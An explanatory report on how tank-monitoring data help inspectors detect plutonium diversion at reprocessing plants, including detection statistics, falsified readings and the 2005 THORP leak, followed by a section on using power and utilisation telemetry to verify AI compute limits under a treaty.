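Here m and v are the mass and volume totals in standard deviations. Suppose their correlation r is 0.9. Removing solution shifts both totals by about the same number of standard deviations, and a shift of one standard deviation in each gives a distance of 1.03, barely more than the 1 that either total would give alone. If the mass shifts by one standard deviation while the volume stays the same, the distance is 2.3, because errors rarely shift one total without the other.

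The two-variable test is therefore most useful when someone replaces what was taken. Suzuki and Burr (2009), in *Self-Authentication of Solution Monitoring Data for Large Reprocessing Facilities*, simulated removals with four tanks in a row and 1,000 random runs. When solution left the second tank and nothing replaced it, only the volumes in the second and third tanks looked abnormal. When nitric acid replaced the lost volume, the density and the uranium and plutonium concentrations revealed the change. Of these, the dip tubes measure only the density.

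In the 2012 study, the team ran Crosier's test on losses of 0.05 to 1 standard deviation per event over 30 events. They set the alarm limit so that 5% of 30-event runs with no loss would cause an alarm. The test was considerably less likely to detect losses from tanks that shipped or received continuously than from tanks that worked in batches.

### Eight kilograms, taken three ways

To convert the team's percentages to kilograms, suppose each batch contains 20 kg of plutonium, spread evenly through the solution, and the tank holds only that batch. A 7% error in a transfer is then 1.4 kg. Suppose also that errors are normally distributed and independent from one event to the next, and that inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, which sets the alarm limit at 1.645 standard deviations.

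If a state takes 8 kg from a single transfer, the loss is 5.7 times the standard deviation of 1.4 kg and above the alarm limit of 2.3 kg, so the test is practically certain to catch it.

If the state takes the 8 kg over 30 transfers, it removes 0.27 kg each time, or 0.19 standard deviations. When the inspectors add up the 30 differences, the sum includes the full 8 kg, but its standard deviation is 1.4 × √30, or 7.7 kg. The loss is therefore only 1.04 standard deviations. The limit for the sum is 12.6 kg, so the chance of an alarm is about 27%.

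If the state takes 0.27 kg from a tank during each of 30 waits, it removes about 8 kg in total. The error for each wait has a standard deviation of 2% of 20 kg, or 0.4 kg, and over 30 waits the errors combine to a standard deviation of 2.2 kg. The total loss is 3.65 times that combined standard deviation, and the test catches it about 98% of the time.

The table repeats the calculation with the other scatter figures.

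| Where the plutonium goes missing | Error per event, kg | 8 kg in one event, standard deviations | Chance of catching it | 8 kg over 30 events, standard deviations of the total | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between batch tanks (7%) | 1.4 | 5.7 | Over 99.9% | 1.04 | 27% |
| Transfer with the scatter in real data (10%) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 99% | 0.73 | 18% |
| Transfer to a tank that ships continuously (11%) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 98% | 0.66 | 16% |
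| Wait (2%) | 0.4 | 20 | Over 99.9% | 3.65 | 98% |

At Rokkasho's design rate, 30 batches of 20 kg would take about five weeks, which is close to the Agency's one-month goal for separated plutonium. A loss of 8 kg spread across a full year's 320 batches would have a 9% chance of detection in the transfers and a 30% chance in the waits, compared with about 6% for the annual plutonium balance.

No other test would improve on the 27% if the loss is steady and the errors are independent and normal. In that case, the best method is to add up all 30 differences and test the total once at the end. Suzuki and Burr make the same point about plutonium balances and cite the Neyman-Pearson lemma as the basis for it. The cumulative-sum test can do better when the loss begins partway through, and it may give a warning weeks earlier.

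How the operator runs the plant also affects what the tank data can reveal. Metcalf (2011), in *Safeguards Envelope Methodology*, tested a hypothetical diversion against real operating data from the Idaho plant. He concluded that the operator could have made the diversion easier to detect by changing some operating conditions, without making the plant less efficient or less safe. The figures above suggest that letting solution rest between transfers is one such change, because it gives inspectors more waits to check and tank data work best during waits.

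### Why the real chances are lower

The example is optimistic in several ways, and its assumption that errors are independent matters most for the waits. Evaporation depends on ventilation and temperature, which may stay unusual for weeks, so neighbouring waits are likely to err in the same direction. If the errors in every pair of the 30 waits had a correlation of only 0.1, the error in the total would grow from 2.2 kg to 4.3 kg, and the chance of detection would fall from 98% to 58%. The Savannah River tank that changed its behaviour after about ten waits is a reason to take such correlation seriously.

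For transfers, the problem is a lasting disagreement between the two tanks' calibrations. A 1% disagreement would add an error of 0.2 kg in the same direction every time, or 6 kg over 30 transfers, and lower the chance of detection from 27% to 21%. Inspectors can estimate the disagreement from past transfers and subtract it. *Solution monitoring*, an earlier Los Alamos simulation of first 3 and then 15 tanks at Rokkasho, explored such corrections. But an average over 100 past transfers has its own error, 0.14 kg in this example, which repeats in every later transfer. Allowing for it gives a 23% chance of detection in the transfers and, by the same calculation, 94% in the waits. More seriously, if the theft was already going on during those past transfers, inspectors will subtract it along with the calibration error.

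The error also grows with the amount in the tank, because the 2% applies to everything it holds. If a tank held three batches, each wait would have an error of 1.2 kg instead of 0.4 kg, and the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss over 30 waits would be 33%.

The example also ignores the laboratory's errors in measuring how much plutonium the solution contains.

### Ninety vessels, thousands of checks

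The example so far has involved only one pair of tanks. Suppose inspectors have to watch 90 vessels, about as many as at Rokkasho, and each needs three checks a day. That makes 8,100 checks in a 30-day month. A 5% false-alarm rate, which seems strict for one check, would produce 405 false alarms a month.

Inspectors can reduce the number by raising the limit, but they will then miss more real losses. The table shows this tradeoff for 8 kg taken in a single transfer.

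| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms a month | Limit, standard deviations | Chance of catching 8 kg, 7% transfer | Chance of catching 8 kg, 11% transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 | 1.64 | Over 99.9% | 98% |
| 1% | 81 | 2.33 | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 3.09 | 99.6% | 71% |
| 0.0006% | 0.05 | 4.37 | 91% | 23% |

In the last row, the limit is one false alarm in the whole plant every 20 months. At that limit, even the abrupt theft has a good chance of going undetected at a tank that ships continuously.

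Slow losses are harder to detect. If inspectors total the transfers and the waits of each vessel once a month, they have 180 totals to test, and a 5% false-alarm rate per test would give nine false alarms on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm that month to 5%, they would have to raise the alarm limit to about 3.45 standard deviations. The higher limit reduces the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg from 98% to 58% if it is spread over 30 waits, and from 27% to less than 1% if it is spread over 30 transfers.

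High limits also depend on the tail of the error distribution, the part inspectors know least about. If a limit should be crossed only six times in a million when nothing has been diverted, 100 past events are too few to check it, and an occasional slug of liquid from a pipe could make the true rate many times higher. *Estimating Alarm Thresholds for Process Monitoring Data under Different Assumptions* (Ticknor, Howell and colleagues, 2013) deals with this problem of very small false-alarm rates and traces such limits back to the control charts that factories adopted in the 1920s.

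Burr, Suzuki, Howell and Hamada expected alarm limits to widen in practice, because people who must review alarms every day will not tolerate many with innocent causes. They also suggested that when an alarm turns out to be an instrument fault, the explanation should go into an archive open to the Agency, without a report each time. This would save inspectors work, but they would have to trust whoever wrote the explanations. In 2012 specialists still judged whether a difference was "significant" largely by eye, and nobody had built a complete system that accounted for the number of tests.

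### Taking 8 kg from the first plutonium cycle

In *Safeguarding the next generation reprocessing plants*, Bakel, Burr and other American and British specialists (2012) examined ways of removing 8 kg of plutonium from the first plutonium cycle, where plutonium leaves the solvent and returns to acid. They chose the cases to test the monitoring and do not claim that a state would be likely to use them.

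One case involved a small, steady loss of solvent around the holding tank that feeds this stage, with extra flow to make up for it. Burr and colleagues considered a plant that processes about 53 kg of plutonium a day and sends 63.7 litres of solvent a minute into the stage. Removing 8 kg of plutonium in 30 days would take 0.5% of the flow, or about 0.3 litres a minute. A typical flow meter is accurate to 1%, about 0.6 litres a minute, so the loss would be hard to see. Even if the same amount were removed in 15 days, the shortest period they considered, the change in flow would only just reach the meter's accuracy.

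A level gauge on the holding tank does much better, because the difference between inflow and outflow accumulates there. If 0.3 litres a minute more leave the tank than enter it, the tank is about 460 litres short after a day. In a tank with a floor area of 4 m², that lowers the surface by more than 11 cm, which Bakel and colleagues judged a level gauge would detect easily. Inspectors need to know independently how much solvent is entering the tank, since the level reflects only the difference between inflow and outflow.

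They also considered a change in the flow of the liquid carrying the chemical that moves plutonium out of the solvent. Even halving that flow would not send much plutonium the wrong way, and a flow meter would easily detect such a large change. They concluded that inspectors could effectively safeguard this stage by watching the level in the solvent tank and the flow of that liquid. That is a firm conclusion to draw from two simple cases, and their summary gives no false-alarm rate or detection probability.

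Burr and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting a similar loss with a flow meter and a plutonium balance. In their example, the monthly balance has a standard deviation of 8 kg and detects an 8 kg loss about 26% of the time. A flow meter with a 1% error, or 12 kg in a month's flow of 1,200 kg, detects it about 16% of the time. Using both raises the chance to 38% but nearly doubles the false-alarm rate, from 5% to almost 10%. If the overall false-alarm rate is held at 5%, the chance falls to 25%, slightly lower than with the balance alone. At that rate, adding the flow meter helps only if it is more accurate. The combined chance is 39% with a 0.5% error and 80% with a 0.25% error.

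Each extra check on tank data also uses up part of the false alarms that inspectors can tolerate, so a weak check can make the whole system slightly worse. But the material balance is weak by itself. Frey, Bakel and colleagues write in *A dissolver diversion scenario illustrating the value of process monitoring* that even the most optimistic methods of near-real-time accountancy have a low probability of detecting a loss of 8 kg at a plant like Rokkasho.

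### If the readings are false

All of these probabilities assume that the readings are genuine. The 2012 simulation paper states this assumption and, because inspectors lack their own gauges on some tanks, describes its results as the operator's chances of detecting a loss rather than the inspectors'. An operator worried about theft by its own staff could use the figures directly. For an inspector who suspects the operator, they are closer to an upper limit, and the inspector's actual chances depend on how well the signals are protected.

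Suzuki and Burr modelled four tanks in a row, with trustworthy gauges on only the first and last, to test how well readings from some tanks can reveal falsified readings from others. If false readings hid a large, sudden loss from the middle tanks, it would still show up at the last tank. A small, steady falsification was much harder to recognise. Over 30 batches it looked like the drift that ordinary calibration errors produce, and the total difference between the first and last tanks followed almost the same course with or without calibration errors. They warned that the comparison gets weaker as the row of unprotected tanks gets longer, which matters at Rokkasho, where the operator owns most of the gauges.

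They then asked whether the risk of being caught might deter an operator, and modelled the two sides as players in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. As expected, the operator was more likely to falsify data at the unprotected tank than at the protected one. But making detection a larger loss for the operator did not reduce falsification at the unprotected tank. They had to assume the payoffs, and concluded that the deterrent effect needed further study.

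## How tank data support the plutonium balance, and what they cannot see

Tank readings also go into the plutonium balance, and they matter most for near-real-time accountancy, the frequent balances that inspectors draw up while the plant runs. Ehinger and Johnson report that specialists studied the method at Tokai from 1978, but inspectors did not start using it until 1991. It let them evaluate the monthly material unaccounted for sooner, though the software was awkward and someone had to interpret its results regularly.

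### Measuring a plant that is still running

For an annual balance, the operator stops the plant and washes the plutonium out of the equipment, so little remains where it is hard to measure. A near-real-time balance is taken while the plant is full of moving solution, which the operator has to measure at the start and end of the period.

Suppose Rokkasho runs at its design rate and separates 175 kg of plutonium every ten days, with an error of 1% on that flow, or 1.75 kg. Suppose also that 200 kg is in process at any time and that the operator can measure it to within 1%, or 2 kg. The standard deviation of the ten-day balance is then:

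σ = √(1.75² + 2² + 2²) = 3.3 kg

The table shows how the measurement of the plutonium in process affects the chance of detecting 8 kg removed within a single ten-day period. The false-alarm rate is 5% for each balance.

| Error in measuring the 200 kg in process | σ of the balance, kg | Chance of catching 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 97% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 78% |
| 3% | 8.7 | 24% |
| 5% | 14.3 | 14% |

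Frequent balances therefore help against a sudden theft only if the operator can measure the plutonium in process well. The closing inventory of one balance is the opening inventory of the next, so an overestimate that hides a loss in one period produces an apparent loss in the next. When inspectors add up a year of balances to look for a slow theft, these inventory errors cancel, except those in the first opening inventory and the last closing inventory. Systematic errors in the flow measurements remain, so the total is hardly better than an annual balance.

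### Too few samples at once

Because the plutonium concentration comes from laboratory samples, an inventory ideally needs one from every tank at the same moment.

Rokkasho has 23 sampling benches in six buildings, and each can sample up to 24 vessels. A needle pierces the seal of an evacuated vial and solution flows in. The vial then travels to the laboratory through aluminium pipes at 20 m a second. Ehinger and Johnson consider the system far better than earlier ones, but it follows a preset program that must be scheduled well in advance. Although JNFL planned and simulated its inventory-taking extensively, it could not provide the simultaneous sampling that the Agency wanted.

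Solution keeps moving between tanks while operators take samples. Suppose an operator samples tank A at 9:00, transfers 2,000 litres containing 20 kg of plutonium from A to B at noon, and samples B at 15:00. Adding the two results would count the 20 kg twice, and the same transfer from B to A would leave it out. Either mistake is more than twice as large as the loss that inspectors are trying to detect.

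The smaller checks about every ten days were meant to make up for the shortage of samples. Suppose the operator has taken plutonium from one of 30 tanks and declared that it is still there. Inspectors who could sample 15 tanks would have a 50% chance of choosing that tank. With only five samples they would have a 17% chance, but three rounds in a month would raise it to 42%, if the false declaration stayed in place and they chose tanks at random each time. They might also find the loss within ten days instead of at the end of the month.

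Holding each check when most of the solution is in verifiable tanks leaves less in pipes and columns, but the operator then knows in advance when the inventory has to look right. A dishonest operator could try to have everything in place for each check and divert material in the days between. Ehinger and Johnson call the need to schedule samples a definite handicap for random checks at short notice.

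### What the tank record adds

The gauges can read every monitored tank at nearly the same moment, but the sampling system cannot work that fast. Inspectors can therefore record the volumes at the cut-off and collect the samples later, provided they know what happened in the tanks in between.

Suppose a tank holds 2,000 litres at noon and an inspector's sample from 18:00 contains 10 g of plutonium per litre. If the record shows that nothing entered or left the tank in between, it held 20 kg of plutonium at noon. If instead 500 litres had arrived at 15:00 with a known concentration of 2 g per litre, the sample would contain 8.4 g per litre. The tank would then hold 21 kg in 2,500 litres, and subtracting the 1 kg that arrived would again give 20 kg at noon. The inspector could not make this correction without the record. The laboratory also has to know the concentration in the tank that sent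 the 500 litres, so one missing sample can affect several tanks.

The record also reduces the need to repeat samples. If an inspector verified the solution in a storage tank on the 1st and its mass has since changed only by normal evaporation, the result still holds on the 10th. Ehinger and Johnson say the tank system at Tokai was useful for maintaining this continuity of knowledge while solution flowed through the plant.

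A sample represents the whole tank only if the solution is well mixed. Suppose 1,000 litres at 4 g per litre flow into a tank that already holds 2,000 litres at 10 g per litre, and the lighter solution stays on top. The tank contains 24 kg of plutonium. If the sample comes from the lower layer, the calculated amount is 10 g per litre × 3,000 litres, or 30 kg, which is 6 kg too high. The pressure record can show that the operator stirred the tank before sampling, because the bubbling used to stir it makes the readings noisy. Afterwards the density should settle, and the level should stay steady while the sample is drawn. The density reading covers only the liquid between the two submerged tips, so this check could miss a layer higher up.

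Some of the plutonium is outside the tanks at each cut-off. Extraction columns and the plutonium evaporator work continuously, and nobody can draw a representative sample of their contents. One way to estimate what they hold is to subtract what the tanks downstream have received from what the tanks upstream have sent, but this soon becomes inaccurate. If 175 kg passes through a column in ten days and the measurements in the tanks on either side differ by 1%, the estimate will be off by 1.75 kg, which may be a large part of what the column holds.

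JNFL instead used its scale models to derive formulas for the columns' contents under particular operating conditions. Tank levels can help supply the flow rates for these formulas, because a feed tank empties at the rate that solution enters the column. The formulas are reliable only under conditions like those of the tests, so inspectors also need to know that the columns were running normally at the cut-off. A steady flow from the feed tank is some evidence that they were.

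Inspectors can measure the plutonium in process more directly once the solution has become powder, using instruments that have no equivalent on the tanks. At Rokkasho, they use 142 neutron detectors on the sealed cabinets of the conversion line to estimate how much plutonium each cabinet holds. Commissioning staff calibrated the detectors by putting known amounts of plutonium into the cabinets.

### How much liquid, but not how much plutonium

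The quantities calculated from pressure and temperature do not identify plutonium. Uranium and nitric acid also make a solution denser, so two tanks with the same level, density and temperature can contain very different amounts of plutonium. In freshly dissolved fuel, plutonium makes up less than 1% of the heavy metal, so density is almost no help in estimating how much plutonium is present.

Someone who removed solution from a tank and replaced it with another liquid could leave the readings looking much the same. In simulations by Suzuki and Burr, density readings revealed when acid had replaced stolen solution, but a liquid more like the original would be harder to detect. Moving liquid in and out may still leave traces in the records of that tank or its neighbours. But to find out whether the plutonium is still there, inspectors have to measure it, either in a sample or by its radiation.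 They can't rely on the operator's declared concentration, because that is what they are trying to check.

A laboratory can measure the plutonium concentration in a sample accurately, but the result applies to one tank at one moment. Specialists near Karlsruhe developed faster instruments called K-edge densitometers, which pass X-rays through a sample and measure a jump in absorption at an energy characteristic of plutonium. These instruments still need a sample from the tank.

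Plutonium can also go missing before the first accurate measurement. Burr and colleagues consider an operator who deliberately dissolves the fuel incompletely, so that some plutonium leaves with the hulls. Undissolved uranium leaves with it, making the solution slightly less dense. In their hypothetical plant, 8 kg over 90 days is 0.17% of the flow, and detecting that loss from the density would require a gauge accurate to better than 0.04%. The random error of the density measurement at Tokai was about 0.1%, even after years of careful work. If the operator took the 8 kg in 15 days, the change would be six times larger and, scaling in proportion, a gauge accurate to about 0.24% would be enough.

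### Neutron instruments for solutions

Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, releasing two or more neutrons almost at once. A neutron coincidence counter registers neutrons that arrive within a tiny fraction of a second of each other and largely filters out those that arrive alone. The rate of these coincidences shows how much plutonium-240 is nearby. Inspectors can then calculate the total plutonium if a laboratory has measured the proportions of its isotopes.

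Curium interferes badly with this method. A gram of curium-244, the most important curium isotope in spent fuel, emits roughly ten thousand times as many fission neutrons as a gram of plutonium-240. Solvent extraction leaves the curium behind with the fission products, so the method works best on purified solution. JAEA and JNFL developed a coincidence system to monitor plutonium in solution directly after purification, according to *Feasibility Study Result of Advanced Solution Measurement and Monitoring Technology* (2018), a summary by researchers from JAEA and Los Alamos.

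The Agency's long-term research plan went further, calling for technology that could follow nuclear material continuously and in real time, as Mukai, Nakamura and colleagues (2016) note in *Feasibility Study of Technology for Pu Solution Monitoring including FP*. The first part of a reprocessing plant, including the input accountability tank, contains plutonium mixed with curium and fission products, whose gamma rays can overwhelm a detector.

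JAEA and the US Department of Energy began a three-year project on this problem in 2015. *Final Report on Feasibility Study of Pu Monitoring and Solution Measurement* (Sekine, Matsuki and colleagues, 2020) describes the work. The team chose a tank at Tokai that holds highly radioactive liquid waste containing the fission products and a little plutonium. They analysed samples of the waste and modelled on a computer how its radiation travels through the tank and the concrete. They measured the dose rate on both sides of the cell wall and designed detectors to suit. After rehearsing on a mock-up, they measured gamma rays and neutrons continuously inside and outside the cell.

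They concluded that combining the two measurements could possibly track changes in the amount of plutonium, but the project's summary gives no figure for the smallest change the detectors could find. Most of the neutrons in such waste come from curium, so a neutron count tracks plutonium only if the ratio of curium to plutonium stays known, the same assumption that specialists dispute for the hulls. The tank was also a storage tank, so it was a severe test of whether the detectors could work in intense radiation, but it did not test whether they could measure plutonium as it flows. The project ended as a feasibility study, and inspectors still depend on samples to determine the amount of plutonium in most of the liquid part of the plant.

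### Could tank data replace some of the checks?

Frequent inventories take a great deal of work from operators and inspectors, so safeguards specialists have asked whether continuous tank data could do part of the job. In an English summary of its work with Los Alamos, JAEA said it wanted to pursue tank monitoring as a substitute for near-real-time accountancy. The Japanese version, JAEA (2009), gives the more modest aim of complementing the results of near-real-time accountancy with numbers. A substitute would let inspectors draw up fewer balances, whereas a complement would only help them interpret the ones they have.

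A plutonium balance cannot show when within its period a loss occurred, so JAEA looked at three alternatives to more frequent accounting: assigning numerical value to cameras and seals, using tank data to account for losses, and drawing up near-real-time balances less often. Tank data can point to a particular tank and hour, and they work well for detecting a large, sudden removal.

Suzuki and Terao (2013) evaluate solution monitoring as part of plant design in *Solution Monitoring Evaluated by Proliferation Risk Assessment and Fuzzy Optimization Analysis*, published in *Science and Technology of Nuclear Installations*. They use a model of the steps a state might take towards a weapon, a game between operator and inspector, and a method for choosing a design when goals such as cost and effectiveness are imprecise. They judge solution monitoring effective as part of a design that weighs risk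 against cost, but acknowledge inherent difficulties because the operator might falsify the readings. They present it as an additional measure of assurance and describe their calculations as feasibility studies, so the paper supports building tank monitoring into a plant more than it supports dropping inventory checks.

Falsified readings would harm the balance as well. Burr and colleagues give a formula for combining two independent tests:

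chance of detection = 1 − (chance that the balance misses) × (chance that the tank data miss)

Two independent tests that each detect a loss 25% of the time would together detect it 44% of the time. But the plutonium balance uses volumes measured with the same dip tubes as the monitoring system. If one wrong calibration or false pressure reading distorts both tests, the second adds little, and in the worst case the combined chance is still 25%. Burr and colleagues recognise that the formula for combining independent tests does not apply when the two methods share instruments, and say that the team was developing others.

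The case for taking fewer samples is fairly strong for a tank that has the inspectors' own gauge, has been sampled once and has had no transfers since, because another sample would mostly confirm the existing record. However, only 12 of the 92 monitored vessels at Rokkasho have such gauges, and solution in the middle of the process rarely stays in one tank for long. The case for dropping the plutonium balances is much weaker, because without fresh concentration measurements the tank record shows how much liquid is present but not how much plutonium it contains.

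### The leak at Sellafield

A large accidental loss at the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield, in north-west England, offers a test with real equipment. The plant processed fuel from British, European and Japanese power stations. In April 2005 a camera revealed a pool of dissolved fuel on the floor of a sealed cell, where a pipe feeding one of the plant's two input accountability tanks had broken.

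The Health and Safety Executive, then the regulator, published its investigation in 2007, and Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)* summarises the findings. About 83,000 litres had leaked, containing about 22 t of nuclear fuel, mostly uranium, with about 160 kg of plutonium (20 significant quantities). The leak began before August 2004 and was probably small until January 2005. The plant recovered the liquid by 14 June, and the investigators found no evidence of harm to workers or the public. A court later fined the operating company £500,000.

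The operator's board of inquiry had already reconstructed the warnings. The table is based on the account by Nuclear Engineering International. The percentages are shipper-receiver differences, the gaps between the reactor's figure for the incoming material and the plant's measurement. The normal limit was 0.45%.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | Difference of 0.59% for the first of three batches of work | None |
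| 28 August 2004 | 50 g of uranium per litre in a sample from the cell's sump | A computer link was down, the laboratory faxed the result, and nobody entered it until the leak was found |
| November 2004 | 9 g of uranium per litre in a second sump | No evidence of any |
| 15 January 2005 | Sump level up by 8 cm and cell temperature by 3 °C | None |
| February 2005 | 61 g of uranium per litre in the second sump | No evidence of any |
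| 17 March 2005 | Difference of 3% for the second batch of work | Staff suspected a calculation error, and work continued |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final differences of 3.9% for the first batch of work and 9% for the third | Managers ordered a camera inspection |

Accounting therefore revealed the leak, but very late. The second batch of work ended on 29 January, and nearly seven weeks passed before anyone noted its difference. The engineer John Large concluded in Greenpeace International's *Leak of Radioactive Liquor in the Feed Clarification Cell at BNG THORP* (2006) that the plant often completed its safeguards paperwork well after a batch had gone through the whole process, sometimes months after. Greenpeace opposes reprocessing, but the dates of the leak support his conclusion.

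The loss was also hard to detect through accounting because the solution escaped from a pipe leading into the accountability tank, before the first accurate measurement. Even a perfect balance of everything after that tank, drawn up every ten days, would have shown nothing wrong. Only a comparison with the reactor's calculated plutonium figure could reveal the loss, and that figure is the least certain in the accounts.

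The tank records also contained evidence of the leak. *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006), which gives the operator's side, reports that the computer's records of transfers into the accountability tank showed growing differences between the volume sent and the volume received. Staff did not routinely look at these records. The paper adds that the difference would have been noticeable only after the leak became large, shortly before accounting found it.

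A rough calculation partly supports them. The two accountability tanks took turns, and only tank B's pipe leaked. If each tank took half the solution, the overall loss of 9% in the third batch of work means that about 18% of the solution sent to tank B was lost. If transfers without loss had a 7% scatter, as in the simulations by Burr and his colleagues, the total difference after four fills of tank B would be 5.1 standard deviations. A running total would then have had about a 95% chance of raising an alarm within those four fills, even with the limit set at 3.45 standard deviations to allow for many vessels. At THORP's usual rate, four fills took about two weeks.

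The early leak would have been harder to detect. An overall difference of 0.59% would mean a 1.2% difference on transfers to tank B, and the running total would need more than 400 fills to reach the same limit. Tank monitoring could probably have found the broken pipe about two months sooner than accounting did, but it would have missed the crack that came first.

THORP had a simpler leak detector, a level gauge in the sump that used bubbling air as a dip tube does. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) reports that the gauge gave more than 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and that operators investigated two of them. The air flow was set too low, probably after maintenance, so the gauge read far below the true level. When technicians reset it, the reading rose from 0.2 m to 1.8 m. The regulator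 also found that the control screens moved older alarms down the page as new ones arrived, and that supervisors took low-level alarms less seriously than high-level ones.

Efforts to improve the accounting had helped to break the pipe. The accountability tanks hung from the ceiling on rods so that the operator could weigh them, and air-driven jets stirred the contents before sampling. According to Burrows and colleagues, from 1996 operators stirred for longer, and with the tanks only partly full, to see whether the plutonium and uranium measurements would improve. The tanks swayed more than their designers had allowed for, and the pipe cracked after roughly 800,000 movements.

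Nobody at THORP was trying to hide the loss, whereas a thief would have had every reason to tamper with the sump gauge and the transfer records. The case therefore shows what tank data can do against an accident, but it is a poor guide to their value against a dishonest operator. It also shows how people treat an unlikely alarm, since everyone the board interviewed believed that a loss this large had to be a paperwork error. An inspector who has dismissed a hundred alarms caused by plugged tubes and badly marked transfers could easily think the same of the next one.

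## What power and utilisation records reveal about an AI cluster

The chips in an AI cluster draw electricity whenever they work, and the operator's software usually logs how busy they are. Continuous records of such measurements are called telemetry. Most of the computation runs on accelerators, mainly GPUs (processors first developed for computer graphics), and a large cluster links thousands of them. Inspectors checking a treaty on AI would want to learn from the records how much computation a cluster has done and what kind it was.

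### Training and inference

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them. In each training step, the chips run text through the model to predict what comes next (the forward pass), work out how much each parameter contributed to the errors (the backward pass), and change the parameters slightly (the optimiser update). Inference, which is using the model to answer requests, needs only the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times the computation of running it through a finished model.

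Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chips process the user's prompt, and their arithmetic circuits limit the speed. In decode, they generate the answer piece by piece and spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. The two phases load a chip differently, which matters for recognising them from outside.

Training largely determines what a model can do, so a treaty meant to stop anyone from building more dangerous models would limit training. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Inference determines how widely a model acts in the world, so a treaty might instead limit inference or make it conditional. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that a model must pass tests of whether it could help someone make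 weapons of mass destruction before large-scale deployment. A cap on total computation would cover training and inference together, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart, but it would also restrict harmless work.

### The signals and who controls them

| Signal | Where someone can measure it | Who controls the measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power | Cable feeding the building | Utility or operator, unless inspectors add a meter | Includes cooling and losses, and batteries can smooth it |
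| Rack or chip power | Supply cables inside the building | Operator, unless inspectors add sensors | Needs many sensors |
| Chip counters, including utilisation | Inside the chip, through its software | Operator | Software can report false values |
| Network traffic | Links between chips | Operator, unless inspectors add taps | Encryption, and links that are hard to reach |
| Cooling | Pipes, pumps and chillers | Operator, unless inspectors add sensors | Responds slowly |

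**Site power** is the easiest signal for an outsider to measure, because a meter can clamp onto the cable that feeds the building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, assume a meter that belongs to the inspectors and shows any tampering. The reading covers everything in the building, so the power used for computing has to be estimated. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) multiplies computing power by 1.2 to get the power of the whole facility. By that ratio, a site that draws 12 MW would use about 10 MW for computing.

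**Rack and chip power** measurements exclude cooling and show more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around a chip's supply cables to pick up the magnetic field of the current. The coil responds only to changes in current, so it can show timing patterns in the workload, but an inspector would need another kind of sensor to measure total energy. The coil also misses any current that reaches the chip through its slot in the server.

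**Chip counters** are the figures a chip reports about itself, such as power, temperature, memory use and utilisation. They are very easy to collect, and operators already use them. However, the standard utilisation figure for an NVIDIA chip is only the percentage of a short period during which at least one program was running on it. A small program that uses a few of the chip's circuits, or one that spends most of its time waiting for data, can produce a reading of 100%. A low figure can also mislead. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* assumes that a chip serving a language model draws at least 43% of its rated power even when a stricter measure, which tracks the chip's processing units, is low, because generating text (decode) uses memory heavily.

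Network traffic could reveal training because chips that train one model together have to exchange results at every step. Baker and colleagues propose devices that intercept the data passing between chips. Intercepting all of it would require manufacturers to redesign some of their fastest hardware, and inspectors couldn't use the data if the operator encrypted it and kept the key.

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, so the heat removed by cooling follows power. Removing 10 MW with water that warms by 10 °C takes a flow of about 240 litres per second. Inspectors could therefore roughly check a power reading with a flow meter and two thermometers. A 5% error in the flow would shift the result by 0.5 MW, enough to run several hundred accelerators. Water and metal also take time to warm up, so cooling measurements don't show the second-by-second pattern of the work.

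Operators also log which job used which chips, but this log explains only part of the variation in power. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) analyses a computing system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where changes in the number of chips assigned to jobs accounted for 31% of the variance in five-minute power changes. The rest came from jobs that were already running.

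The total also depends on how the readings are added up. That analysis finds a peak of 66.1 kW for the chips, while *Short-Term Load Forecasting for AI-Data Center* (2025), which uses data from the same system, reports 45 kW for its 448 GPUs. The higher figure includes an assumed 40 W for every chip without a job, but that could add at most 18 kW, which doesn't explain the whole 21 kW difference. Neither figure includes ordinary processors, cooling or losses in the building.

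### From megawatts to operations

Suppose a cluster's computing equipment draws a steady 10 MW for 30 days. Suppose also that each accelerator, with its share of the server and network, needs 1.4 kW and can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. These are round figures, and the rate is close to that of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used chip. Real work never reaches the peak rate, because chips wait for data and for each other. If they achieve 35% of it, the estimate is:

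accelerators = 10,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 7,100

operations = accelerators × peak rate × efficiency × time

= 7,100 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴

The efficiency is a guess, and the answer changes in proportion to it.

| Efficiency | Operations in 30 days | Days to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 810 |
| 35% | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 463 |
| 50% | 9.3 × 10²⁴ | 324 |

The other steps add smaller errors. If the inspectors had only the site's reading of 12 MW, and the true ratio of site power to computing power were 1.1 or 1.3 instead of 1.2, the computing power would be 10.9 or 9.2 MW instead of 10 MW, a difference of less than 10%.

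Inspectors also have to know which chips the cluster contains. An older NVIDIA chip, the A100, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Kimpson and colleagues found that it drew about 370 W when fully busy. If the rest of the server doubles that to 740 W per chip, 10 MW would run about 13,500 A100s. At 35% efficiency, they would perform 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days, a little over half the estimate for the newer chips.

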